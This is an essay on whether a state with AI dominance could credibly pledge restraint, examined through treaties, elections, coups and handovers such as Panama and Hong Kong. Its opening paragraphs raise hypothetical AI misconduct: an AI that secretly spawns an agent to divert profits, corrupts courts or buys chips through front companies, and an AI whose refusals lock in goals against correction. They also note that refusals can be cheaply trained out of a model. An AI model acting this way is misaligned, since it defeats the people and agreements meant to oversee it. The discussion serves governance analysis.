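Developers could train the AI itself to refuse to help dominate other countries, or build limits into the chips it runs on, but a later government could try to make replacements without these limits. Anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its refusals cheaply by further training. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study chips with a built-in processor that checks or restricts what the chips do. They warn that a state could tamper with these chips, secretly manufacture others without the processor, or stockpile unrestricted ones. They propose overseeing factories and thoroughly testing one chip in every thousand, which would give a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. Patell and Guest also consider an AI that refuses to help build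 any successor without the same limits. But that could stop people from correcting mistakes in the AI's goals, and a government could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent. Limits built into AI or chips would therefore bind a later government only while others could inspect its chip factories and data centres.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe has pointed out another way AI could undermine an agreement. States and companies act only through their agents, so a promise is worth little if those agents will not carry it out. He imagines two companies agreeing to share the profits from advanced AI. One has an AI that will break the law to enrich the company's shareholders. The AI could create a second agent that earns money in secret and sends it straight to them. The money would never pass through the company, so its partner could not claim a share. The AI might also corrupt the courts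 that would hear the partner's complaint.

A state's AI could weaken a deposit in much the same way. While the government kept its chips abroad as promised, AI agents working for its armed forces could buy replacements through front companies, perhaps without ministers knowing. O'Keefe proposes building AI systems that obey the law and letting the other side check that they do. This would make many agreements easier to trust, but it depends on the same inspections, and on laws that the dominant state cannot rewrite at will.

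### Before dominance, or not at all

North and Weingast thought that Parliament would probably have lost its struggle with the Crown if England's kings had had a standing army like those of France and Spain. AI dominance would give a state a similar advantage. Once a state has it, nobody can make it hand over chips or accept inspectors, and it may be able to take back whatever it gave up. So it has to give power away earlier, when it has the least reason to think this is necessary. Its leaders are not yet tempted to dominate anyone and may sincerely believe that they never will be. They are also racing against rivals, so putting chips in another country's hands looks like a pointless risk. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today.

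A state might accept them while it still doubts that it will win. Suppose two states are competing and, as in the earlier examples, the winner would gain 60 by exploiting its dominance and the loser would lose 100. A treaty that effectively bound the winner would be worth zero to both. Without the treaty, a state with an even chance of winning expects to lose 20 (half of 60 minus half of 100), so it should sign. A state that puts its chances at 90 per cent expects to gain 44, so it should refuse. The break-even point is a 62.5 per cent chance of winning. By this reasoning, the best time for a treaty is before either side feels sure of its lead. President Trump's remark about not opening up "when you're leading" suggests that the United States may already have passed that point.

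A state confident of winning the AI race might still sign out of fear. If its rival would otherwise start a war that lowered each side's payoff by 20, even a state certain to win the race would do better to sign. Earl Grey's government faced a similar choice when it extended the vote. But the rival must be able to make that threat, and the threat may become less believable as the leading state pulls ahead.

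A leader that refuses to give up much power at once might agree to do so in stages, moving more of its chips abroad each time its AI reached a new level. Completing the early stages would prove little about whether it would complete the later ones, because, as Leskelä observes, even an agent that plans to cheat later has good reason to behave honestly while the stakes are low. The early stages would be useful mainly as a warning, because if the leader missed one, its rivals would find out while they could still respond.

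## Do pledges survive elections?

A plan to move a leading state's AI chips abroad in stages could take ten years. The United States would hold two or three presidential elections in that time, and opponents of the plan could win any of them. Democracies have long been seen as bad at keeping promises because voters change their minds. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, described this view but argued that democratic values and institutions should also help these countries keep their promises. A president who wants to break a promise may need money from the legislature, and may have to defend the decision in court and then to voters.

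A new democratic leader may have less desire than a new autocrat to break a predecessor's pledge. Mattes (2023) points out in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* that an American president needs about half the vote, whereas a military ruler can depend on a tiny group. Successive presidents will therefore share some supporters, while successive military rulers may share none. In a closely divided country, though, the overlap can be very small. If the same people vote in two elections and candidates from opposing parties each win 51 per cent, as few as 2 per cent of voters may have supported both.

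### What happened to alliances

Most of the evidence comes from military alliances, which are promises about the future with a clear text and a known end. Gaubatz found that alliances between two democracies lasted longer than the rest. Alliances between a democracy and a non-democracy had no such advantage, so the result gives China little reason to trust an American pledge. Many of the democratic alliances also faced the same enemy for decades after 1945, which would have held them together anyway.

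Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, objected that how long an alliance lasts is weak evidence of whether its members keep their word. States choose which relationships to put in writing, and democracies may gain the most from doing so because their informal promises are weak. Organised interest groups can capture policy, and a new government may serve different groups from the old one. Gartzke and Gleditsch therefore looked at whether allies joined in when their partners were fighting, and found that democracies were less likely to do so.

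Their test has a weakness too, because attackers usually avoid a country whose allies seem certain to defend it, so the wars that do break out involve a disproportionate number of doubtful allies. If potential attackers expect democracies to be more reliable allies, democracies will seldom have a chance to prove it. The wording of the promise also matters, because many alliances require help only against a particular enemy or in a particular region. In 2000, Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell checked what each treaty required and found that allies had kept their promises in about three quarters of the wars they studied between 1816 and 1944.

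Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, came closest to testing whether a successor keeps an inherited promise. They studied alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001 and recorded each time a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. The change from Jimmy Carter to Ronald Reagan counts, but the change from Reagan to his vice-president, George H. W. Bush, does not. After a change in supporting groups, non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end, but democracies were no more or less likely to do so.

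Alliances provide the best evidence that a pledge can survive an election that brings in a government with different aims. But many democracies need their legislature's approval to join an alliance, so the government has already had to win over some of its opponents. A president doesn't have to do that to make a promise in a fact sheet.

### Votes, sanctions and trade

A government can change its votes in the United Nations General Assembly without asking its legislature, just as it can drop an AI pledge made in a fact sheet. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll, 2015) compared countries' votes before and after a new leader took over. Votes shifted more when the new leader relied on different supporters than the previous one, though this effect was weaker in democracies. Smith (2016) also found that a change of leader shifted votes most in countries where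 leaders depended on few supporters.

Democracies were therefore steadier even where the legislature had little say, which supports Mattes's point about shared supporters. But a General Assembly vote seldom helps or harms a country much, so leaders may not bother to change how their country votes. A president tempted to exploit AI dominance would have much stronger reasons to change policy.

In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (2022), Leeds and Mattes extended the work to economic sanctions and trade. Their data ran from 1919 to 2018 and covered countries with more than 500,000 people. Democracies were at least as steady as other states in all four areas, and often steadier. In trade, however, new leaders with different supporters changed policy in democracies too. Mattes explains that trade has obvious winners and losers at home, so it divides voters more than most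 foreign policy does.

Voters might barely notice an AI pledge while it required no sacrifice from them. If contractors stood to earn billions by breaking it, or a religious movement saw a chance to spread its faith by doing so, the pledge would become more like a tariff, with interest groups pressing the government to change it.

Mattes warned in 2023 that polarisation could end the policy continuity she and Leeds had found. Parties that no longer compete for the same voters have less reason to keep each other's policies, and may undo them simply because the other side made them. She still expected continuity on trade whoever won the 2024 American election, but in 2025 President Trump raised tariffs to their highest level in decades.

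### How a president leaves an agreement

A US president can make an executive agreement instead of asking the Senate to approve a treaty. Some of these agreements rely on a statute, and others on presidential powers alone. Presidents can also make political commitments, which are not legally binding. A president who made an agreement without Congress can generally withdraw from it the same way, and so can the next president.

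The US Constitution does not mention withdrawal from treaties, and a president has ended one without asking the Senate. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would recognise the government in Beijing and end the American defence treaty with Taiwan, giving the one year's notice that the treaty required. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled for them, but an appeals court reversed the decision. On 13 December 1979, 19 days before the treaty was due to end, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument. Four justices in *Goldwater v. Carter* considered the dispute a political question that courts should not decide. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought it was too early to decide because Congress had not formally opposed the president.

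No majority agreed on who was right, and courts have avoided the question since. A district court also dismissed a challenge by members of Congress to George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet missile defences. In *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, the law professor Curtis Bradley told E&E News that presidents had made almost all American treaty withdrawals of the past 50 years on their own.

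Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* sets out the mainstream legal view that a president may leave a treaty if international law allows it and neither an act of Congress nor the Senate's original resolution of consent limits withdrawal. The Senate could therefore try to protect an AI treaty by consenting only if it gets a say in any withdrawal. A president might still claim that this condition was unconstitutional, as presidents' lawyers have claimed about statutes that restrict withdrawal.

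Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues that leaving an agreement should require as much support from Congress as joining it did. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* applies this principle even to agreements that Congress never voted on, if Congress knew about and supported them when the president made them. This rule would make a pledge harder to abandon, but Nevitt and Patel (2026) note in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that courts have not adopted it.

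On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of more than 60 international agreements and organisations. They included the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved without opposition in 1992. A later president could probably rely on that vote to rejoin. Becoming a party again takes 90 days, and returning to the Paris Agreement takes another 30, so a president who took office in January 2029 could have the country back in both by May.

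Being able to rejoin easily helps a climate treaty more than it would help an AI pledge. A state that rejoins the climate convention can start cutting emissions again. But if a neighbour's broadcaster had favoured one party during the four years a state spent outside an AI pledge, the neighbour would already have held an election, and rejoining would not undo it.

Outsiders may not know which promises a new president has inherited. A US statute requires the State Department to disclose international agreements and certain non-binding ones. *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the legal publication Lawfare accuses the department of failing to do so under Trump. On 31 August a federal court rejected most of the government's motion to dismiss the case. If a president promised restraint in an unpublished document, the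 next one could drop the promise without voters or most other countries finding out.

### Four presidents and a canal

The United States kept its promise to give Panama the canal, although many Americans hated the idea. Carter and Panama's ruler, Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties on 7 September 1977. One would transfer the canal at the end of 1999, and the other committed both countries to keeping it neutral permanently. The Senate approved each by 68 votes to 32, one more than it needed. Reagan had made opposing the transfer a central theme of his 1976 campaign for the Republican nomination.

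Reagan won the presidency in 1980 and carried on with the canal's transfer. By then the treaties had taken effect, the American-run Canal Zone had ceased to exist, and Panama had begun to receive land and a share of the canal's management. In December 1989 President Bush sent troops to overthrow Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, but did not use the resulting military control of the country to keep the canal. A Panamanian became the canal's administrator in 1990, and Bill Clinton's government completed the transfer at noon on 31 December 1999.

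Breaking the promise to hand over the Panama Canal would have been hard. American commanders had thought that protecting the canal against a hostile population could take 100,000 troops. It was easy to sabotage, and shipping companies needed it to stay open. Many Americans would have resented its loss, but shipping companies could use it just as well under Panamanian management. Each stage of the handover also gave more Panamanians jobs and land that a later American president would have had to take away.

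After the United States handed over the Panama Canal in 1999, a president who wanted it back would have had to seize it. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out military force and said in his inaugural address that the United States was "taking it back". He complained about high fees and claimed that China was operating the canal, which Panama denied. Panama soon left China's Belt and Road investment programme and agreed to let American forces train at former US bases. In January 2026 its Supreme Court annulled a Hong Kong company's contract to run ports at both ends of the canal.

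The United States gained concessions by threatening to take back the Panama Canal, even though it did not regain it. A dominant AI state could likewise keep hinting that it might drop its pledge, and win new concessions each time it agreed not to.

Trump's claim about China concerned the Panama Canal's neutrality, the part of the bargain with no end date. The United States could complete the transfer of the canal in a single act, and its part was then largely done. An AI pledge is more like the neutrality treaty, because every later government has to keep it.

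### The Iran deal ended with a signature

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Forty-seven Republican senators had already told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". The deal was an unsigned document based on "voluntary measures". According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), both the Obama and Trump administrations treated it as a political commitment, not a legally binding one.

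Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had to do much of its part at the start. By January 2016 it had shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, removed roughly two thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. In return, President Obama suspended American sanctions, largely through waivers that presidents had to renew every few months, but the laws behind the sanctions remained in place. International inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but on 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and ordered the sanctions reimposed.

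Few Americans lost money when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, because most US companies had never regained permission to trade with Iran. Boeing was an exception, with an order from Iran's national airline for 80 aircraft, but it had not delivered any. Britain, France and Germany wanted to save the deal, but their largest companies left Iran because they could not risk losing access to American banks and customers.

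This was a small version of the problem with AI dominance. Allies objected to the breach, but American financial power made their companies help carry it out. The United States still faced some consequences. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. When President Biden's officials tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it, which they could not give. In June 2025 Trump, back in office, ordered the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites.

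### In and out of Paris

Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016 as an executive agreement. Each country sets its own emissions target, which the agreement does not legally oblige it to meet. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but a country could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and leaving took another year after that. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the election. Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again in February 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement.

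The three-year delay had already passed when Trump ordered another withdrawal on his first day back in office in 2025, so the US left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026. It is due to leave the parent convention in 2027. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reported in November that 18 members of the House had travelled to the UN climate conference in Turkey to press for cooperation.

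The United States had also largely stopped participating before its formal membership ended. Just Security notes that in 2025, while still a party to the convention, it stayed away from key meetings and failed to submit a compulsory report on its emissions. An exit delay prevents a new president from changing the state's legal position immediately, but it does not make officials do what the agreement requires in the meantime.

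Supporters of climate policy had tried to create groups that would benefit from it and defend it. In 2022 Congress created large tax credits for clean energy, and much of the investment that followed went to areas represented by Republicans. In July 2025 a Republican Congress still ended the credits early for wind, solar and electric cars, but it kept support for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries for longer. New factories and jobs seem to have saved parts of the policy, especially those Republicans already liked.

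| | Panama Canal | Iran nuclear deal | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaties with the Senate's consent | Political commitment | Executive agreement |
| What the other side held | Territory, and later the canal itself | The ability to exceed the deal's limits on enrichment if the US left | Little that it could withhold |
| Main American interest in keeping the promise | A working canal without a guerrilla war | A few large export orders | Clean-energy investment |
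| What a hostile successor had to do | Halt a transfer already under way, or seize the canal after 1999 | Bring back suspended sanctions | Give notice and wait |
| Outcome | Transfer completed | US left in 2018 | US left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 |

The canal treaties had the strongest legal form, but that alone cannot explain why they survived. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by a much wider margin, 88 votes to 2, and Bush still withdrew from it on his own. Needing 67 senators may have helped the canal treaties indirectly, because Carter had to persuade some Republicans, who then had a stake in the result. The handover of land and jobs probably helped more. The three cases differ in too many ways to show how much each difference contributed, but they suggest that a pledge is safer when a successor would have to take something back from people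 who can resist.

### American AI policy changed hands in 2025

Biden signed executive order 14110 in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed order 14179, which made American AI dominance the goal and directed agencies to review what they had done under the old order. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, point out that agencies had already completed most of the tasks in Biden's order. Agencies kept the knowledge they had gained, but the reporting duty ended with the revocation.

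The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's government set up to test advanced models, survived the election, but the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It kept working with AI companies on voluntary tests, although *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes a narrower programme that focuses on cybersecurity and on whether AI systems do what their makers intend. The programme no longer focuses on bias or misinformation.

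Controls on selling advanced chips to China also outlasted the election, but in a weaker form. Biden introduced them in 2022 and, in his last week in office, added a "diffusion rule" that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. Trump's government withdrew that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

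A statute lasted better than the orders. At the end of Trump's first term, Congress overrode his veto of a defence bill that contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The act directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to develop guidance on AI risks, which NIST published under Biden in 2023. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the guidance but directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity. The law therefore kept NIST working on AI risks through two changes of party, though each president influenced what the agency said.

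Commitments to other countries followed no single pattern. In 2023 the United States led a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 55 countries endorsed, but it declined to join a new declaration that about 35 countries signed at a summit in Spain in February 2026. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The understanding that Trump's treasury secretary described in November 2026 extends the same idea to other military decisions, though its wording is much less clear. Official talks with China on AI, which began in Geneva in 2024, resumed in 2026 under Trump's preferred name.

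Trump kept or revived what he could use for his own purposes and present as his own policy. Tests for dangerous cyber capabilities fit his government's concern with national security, and talks with Xi gave him a diplomatic success. His supporters saw the rules he dropped as obstacles to American companies or as part of the other party's politics. This is only one change of government, and it involved few promises that required much sacrifice to keep.

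The change of government also did not really test a promise not to dominate. Both governments wanted the United States to lead in AI, and disagreed mainly about how. Werbach quotes a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, who described the aim as having American models on American hardware do as much of the world's AI work as possible. Werbach expects the government to see this as a source of leverage too. For a smaller state that fears dependence on American systems, the aim of leading in AI may therefore be both the most stable part of American policy and the most worrying.

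### When losing an election becomes more dangerous

The countries in these studies could usually expect some response when they broke a promise. Panama's threat to the canal carried weight because guarding it would take many soldiers. If machines could do that work, an American candidate could promise to take the canal back without asking voters to risk their children's lives. Courts and legislatures might still object, but they would have fewer allies among exporters, soldiers and ordinary voters if foreigners could no longer do the country much harm. Democracies may therefore be less likely to keep a pledge once they are dominant than their record of keeping alliances suggests.

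The parties would still have reason to fear each other. An AI system that could quietly sway a neighbouring country's election could probably sway one at home, so the opposition would want to know how the government was using it. An authority that inspected the system to protect foreigners would also protect the opposition. The pledge would then have domestic supporters who can vote, unlike the foreigners it protects.

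Suppose that a pledge binding both parties is worth zero to each. Without it, each party would gain 40 from using the state's dominance as it wished and lose 60 if its opponents did so. (These numbers are invented.) A party with an even chance of winning the next election would expect to lose 10 without the pledge, so it should support one. It would refuse only if it thought its chance of winning was above 60 per cent. As with a treaty between rival states, the parties are most likely to agree before either is confident of gaining power.

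A party's calculation may change once it is in office. If it believes that AI has raised its chance of staying in power to 80 per cent, it expects to gain 20 without the pledge, so it will want to drop it. The opposition would then lose both its protection and much of its chance of winning.

An incumbent that expects to lose has a worse temptation, which is to refuse to leave office. In an ordinary election, the losing party gives up control of the budget and can try again in a few years. But if the winner will inherit AI dominance without reliable limits on its use, the losing party may fear that there won't be another fair election. Its leaders could then persuade themselves that staying in power is the only way to stop their opponents from doing so permanently.

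## Do pledges survive coups and new rulers in autocracies?

An incumbent who lost an election and refused to leave office would in effect be staging a coup. International law would still bind the state to its earlier promises, because a state's obligations continue no matter how its rulers take power.

William Howard Taft, the chief justice of the United States, applied this rule in *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923), an arbitration between Britain and Costa Rica. In January 1917 Costa Rica's secretary of war, Federico Tinoco, used the armed forces to overthrow President Alfredo González, claiming that González was seeking re-election against a constitutional limit. Tinoco then won a presidential election by about 61,000 votes to 259. He governed until he resigned and left for Europe in August 1919. The restored government cancelled his contracts, and Britain brought claims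 on behalf of a bank and an oil company that lost money.

Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's government had been unconstitutional and that Britain had never recognised it. Taft rejected both arguments, reasoning that Tinoco could bind the state because he had controlled the country and its people had accepted him. Taft's ruling is hard to reconcile with Putin's suggestion in 2014 that a revolution might have made Ukraine a new state to which Russia owed nothing.

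Britain still won very little. The oil contract included tax exemptions that only Tinoco's full congress could grant, but only one chamber had approved it, so it was invalid under Tinoco's own constitution. The bank had paid out $200,000 when it should have known that Tinoco and his brother wanted the money for themselves. It got a $100,000 mortgage on the dead brother's estate.

An AI pledge would therefore outlast a coup in law only if it was legally binding and the government that made it had followed its own procedures. A pledge made in a fact sheet would not be legally binding. The rule can also harm the countries a pledge is meant to protect. If a dominant state's friends seized power in a neighboring country and signed away control of its broadcasting, a later elected government would probably be bound by the contract. Taft could rule on the case only because Costa Rica had agreed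 to let him, and a dominant state could refuse to accept arbitration.

### The Bolsheviks refuse to pay

Russia was the world's largest net international debtor just before the revolution of 1917, according to Cyprus Mail's *The Bolsheviks to Putin* (2022). In February 1918, a decree of the Soviet Central Executive Committee annulled all foreign loans "unconditionally and without any exceptions". The Bolsheviks had never wanted these debts and thought the tsars' industrialisation had failed the workers. Hassan Malik, a debt analyst who wrote a book on the episode, told the Cyprus Mail that investors had not taken the threat of default seriously because they thought the Bolsheviks would do themselves too much harm by carrying it out. Investors had assumed that the penalties that kept the tsars paying would also deter Lenin.

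Many investors still hoped to be repaid. Oosterlinck (2004), in *Why Do Investors Still Hope?*, tracked the Paris price of a Russian bond issued in 1906. The day after the repudiation, it traded at 55 per cent of its face value. It never fell below 45 per cent before the end of 1919, and that October it reached 62.5 per cent as anti-Bolshevik armies advanced. Oosterlinck argues that investors expected someone else to pay, such as a new Russian government, the countries breaking away from Russia, or France, which had helped to sell the bonds. Trading was thin for months at a time, so the prices only roughly reflect what most holders believed.

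French holders of tsarist bonds waited until the 1990s for a settlement. The Moscow Times' *France Moves to Settle Tsarist Debts* reported that France had claimed about $30 billion and accepted $400 million, a little over 1 per cent. The agreement allowed Russia to issue bonds in France again. Lenders had punished Russia for most of a century without changing Soviet policy. Governments resumed dealings sooner, with Britain signing a trade agreement with Soviet Russia in 1921 and the United States recognising the Soviet government in 1933.

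A boycott can work on a government that wants to borrow, though it may take decades. In 1834 Portugal repudiated bonds issued by a rival claimant to the throne, and French bondholders kept its new loans out of the French market until it settled 57 years later, in 1891.

### How often do coups happen?

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who keep a widely used list of coups, define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Coups and regimes*, a working paper that uses their data, reports 491 attempts between 1950 and 2023, or about one per country every 25 years. Of these, 245 succeeded. Another database, cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel*,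 lists 601 attempts since 1946, about half of them successful.

Coups and coup attempts have continued since 2023. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* describes how soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in the autumn of 2025 and tried but failed to do so in Benin that December. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) recounts how General Abdourahamane Tchiani's junta, which had itself seized power in 2023, survived a coup attempt on 29 August 2026 after soldiers fought forces loyal to him for several hours.

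The figures in *Coups and regimes* imply about 16 coup attempts per hundred years of military rule, 7 under personal dictators and 3 under dominant parties such as China's. With half of attempts succeeding, a dominant-party state would face about a 1.5 per cent chance of a successful coup each year. If every successful coup ended the pledge, the total risk to the pledge would pass 20 per cent, the rival's limit in the earlier examples, in the fifteenth year. This average is probably too high for China, where no army coup has succeeded since the Communists took power in 1949. But a month after Mao died in 1976, his successor had Mao's widow and three of her allies arrested, which many historians call a coup.

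Some new rulers drop foreign commitments quickly. In March 2024 Niger's junta revoked the agreement that let about 1,000 American troops work in the country. The troops left within six months and gave up a drone base that had cost more than $100 million.

Egypt's peace treaty with Israel has lasted much longer. President Anwar Sadat signed it in 1979, and Islamist soldiers assassinated him two years later. Since then Egypt has had an uprising, a president from the Muslim Brotherhood (a movement long hostile to the treaty) and, in 2013, a coup, but every government has kept the peace. By 1982 Israel had returned all of the Sinai peninsula except a small disputed strip, so Egypt already had most of what it had bargained for. But Israel was strong enough to take the peninsula back. The United States also gives Egypt's armed forces about $1.3 billion in most years, so the people best placed to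 overthrow the government had the most to lose from breaking the treaty. Designers of an AI pledge could copy this by ensuring that the generals and engineers who might seize the AI systems would lose from breaking it, though a dominant state's army would hardly need foreign money.

### When the ruler dies and the regime survives

Most autocracies outlive a ruler who dies in office. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime remained intact through the following year in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when rulers left office in other ways, including coups and civil wars.

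The gap does not mean that a peaceful death protects a regime. A ruler who dies in office has avoided overthrow, often by removing rivals, whereas a coup may happen because the regime is already weak. Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) quotes a researcher who found that personal dictators are vulnerable early on, but that those who last 20 years most often die in office.

A regime may survive its leader while its policies do not. In 2005, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested how much individual leaders matter by comparing economic growth in the five years before and after a leader's death. They used only deaths from illness or accidents, because the timing of these should have little to do with the economy, whereas countries often change leaders because the economy is doing badly. They had growth figures for 57 such deaths since the Second World War.

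Economic growth changed more around these leaders' deaths than at other times, for better in some countries and for worse in others, which suggests that leaders affect growth. Jones and Olken estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. They found the effect in autocracies, especially where no parties or legislature restrained the ruler, but found no clear effect in democracies. These findings concern growth, not promises to foreigners, but a ruler who can redirect the economy can probably redirect foreign policy too.

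Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, died in 2016 after about 25 years in power. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over, but the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, did so instead. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, writing for Good Authority, still called the transition "remarkably unremarkable". The ruling elite stayed in place, but within two years Mirziyoyev had freed the exchange rate, reopened border crossings with Tajikistan and dropped Uzbekistan's opposition to a Tajik dam. Karimov had warned that disputes over such dams could lead to war. Tajikistan gained from the change, but it had no more control over Mirziyoyev's choice than over Karimov's.

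Autocracies change leaders less often than democracies. China has changed its top leader five times since 1949, while the United States has changed presidents fourteen times. Each Chinese succession would therefore have to be almost three times as risky for a pledge as each American one for the total risk to be higher in China.

### Rulers who rewrite the rules

A party that wants orderly successions can limit how long anyone may rule. After Mao's rule for life, China's leaders adopted a constitution in 1982 that limited presidents to two consecutive five-year terms. The National People's Congress removed the limit on 11 March 2018, two weeks after the public learned of the proposal, by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions. Xi Jinping began his third term as president in 2023.

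The limit had never covered the most powerful posts, the leadership of the Communist Party and command of the armed forces. Only custom limited how long someone could hold those, and Jiang Zemin kept command of the army for about a year and a half after he gave up the presidency in 2003. Xi could probably have gone on ruling without the amendment. But removing the limit ended an expectation that power would change hands every ten years, and made China's policy depend more on one person's aims and health. If Xi made an AI pledge and then changed his mind, the party would have one fewer regular occasion to replace him.

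Mila Versteeg and four co-authors (2020) examined presidents worldwide who had reached their term limits since 2000. About a third of them tried to stay in office. None ignored the constitution outright. Most tried to amend it, while others wrote a new one and restarted the count of their terms, persuaded judges to reinterpret the limit, delayed elections or put a loyal placeholder in office. About a third of the attempts failed, mostly because of popular resistance. Courts rarely stopped a president, though Colombia's Constitutional Court did so in 2010.

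Rulers would probably treat an AI pledge the same way. They would have less need to renounce it publicly if their lawyers could interpret it as allowing whatever they wanted to do. An autocrat who appoints the judges need not worry that the courts will disagree.

Attempts to stay in office past a term limit can also lead to coups. Tinoco used such an attempt to justify his 1917 coup. In 2010 soldiers in Niger overthrew President Mamadou Tandja after he dissolved a court that had opposed his plan to extend his rule.

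### Fifty years for Hong Kong

China's pledge on Hong Kong is one of the closest precedents for a long-term AI pledge, because a rising state promised to leave a much smaller society's way of life alone for fifty years. Britain had taken Hong Kong Island by treaty in 1842 and leased most of the rest in 1898 for 99 years. China's Communist government rejected those treaties as unequal bargains that foreigners had forced on earlier rulers, but let Britain stay until the lease ran out.

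Margaret Thatcher and China's premier, Zhao Ziyang, signed the Joint Declaration on 19 December 1984. Under it, China would take over Hong Kong on 1 July 1997. Hong Kong would run its own affairs, apart from defence and foreign policy, and would keep its courts, its capitalist economy and its freedoms of speech, the press and assembly. China declared that these policies would "remain unchanged for 50 years". The two governments registered the document with the United Nations as a treaty and set up a joint group that met until 2000 to discuss its implementation. The treaty named no court or arbitrator to settle disputes.

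In 1984 Britain's economy was almost twice the size of China's at market exchange rates. By 2020 China's was more than five times the size of Britain's. Hong Kong's economy was about 18 per cent the size of the mainland's in 1997, 10 per cent in 2003 and less than 3 per cent in 2017. These figures somewhat overstate the decline in Hong Kong's importance to China, because Chinese companies still raised a great deal of foreign money there.

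Protest worked at first in Hong Kong. The government withdrew a security bill in 2003 after about half a million people marched against it, and Beijing accepted the decision. In 2014, a Chinese diplomat told a British member of parliament that the Joint Declaration had applied only until the handover. On 30 June 2017, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lu Kang, called the declaration a historical document that no longer had any practical significance. Britain replied that it was still a binding treaty.

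Huge protests began in 2019 over a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. The Hong Kong government withdrew that bill too, but the protests continued, with serious violence. On 30 June 2020 China's top legislative committee passed a national security law for the territory. Hong Kong's legislature had no vote, and residents could not read the text until the law took effect that night. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with sentences of up to life in prison, and lets mainland security officers work in Hong Kong outside the jurisdiction of its courts. The newspaper *Apple Daily* closed a year later, after police arrested senior staff and the authorities froze its assets. China also cut the directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90, and had a committee vet every candidate.

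Beijing says it has kept its word. It argues that the policies in the Joint Declaration were China's own and that Britain gained no right to supervise them. It also argues that national security is the central government's responsibility in every country. Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the security law required by its constitution, the Basic Law. The territory still has its common law, currency and low taxes, and Beijing argues that its own security law restored the order on which these depend. In 2022 Xi said there was no reason to change "one country, two systems", as the arrangement is known, and that China must keep to it for the long term.

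Britain declared the security law a clear and serious breach of the treaty, and in March 2021, after the electoral changes, it announced that China was in a state of "ongoing non-compliance". Britain's case seems strong on the press and on policing, because the treaty promised specific freedoms and made public order the responsibility of Hong Kong's government. It is weaker on elections, since the treaty said only that the legislature would be "constituted by elections" and allowed the head of government to be chosen through local consultations. But even where China kept its promises as it interpreted them, many people in Hong Kong did not get what they had expected from the treaty.

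The punishment was modest, and China did not change course. Britain suspended its extradition treaty with Hong Kong and offered millions of people there a route to citizenship. The United States ended the territory's special trade status and imposed sanctions on officials.

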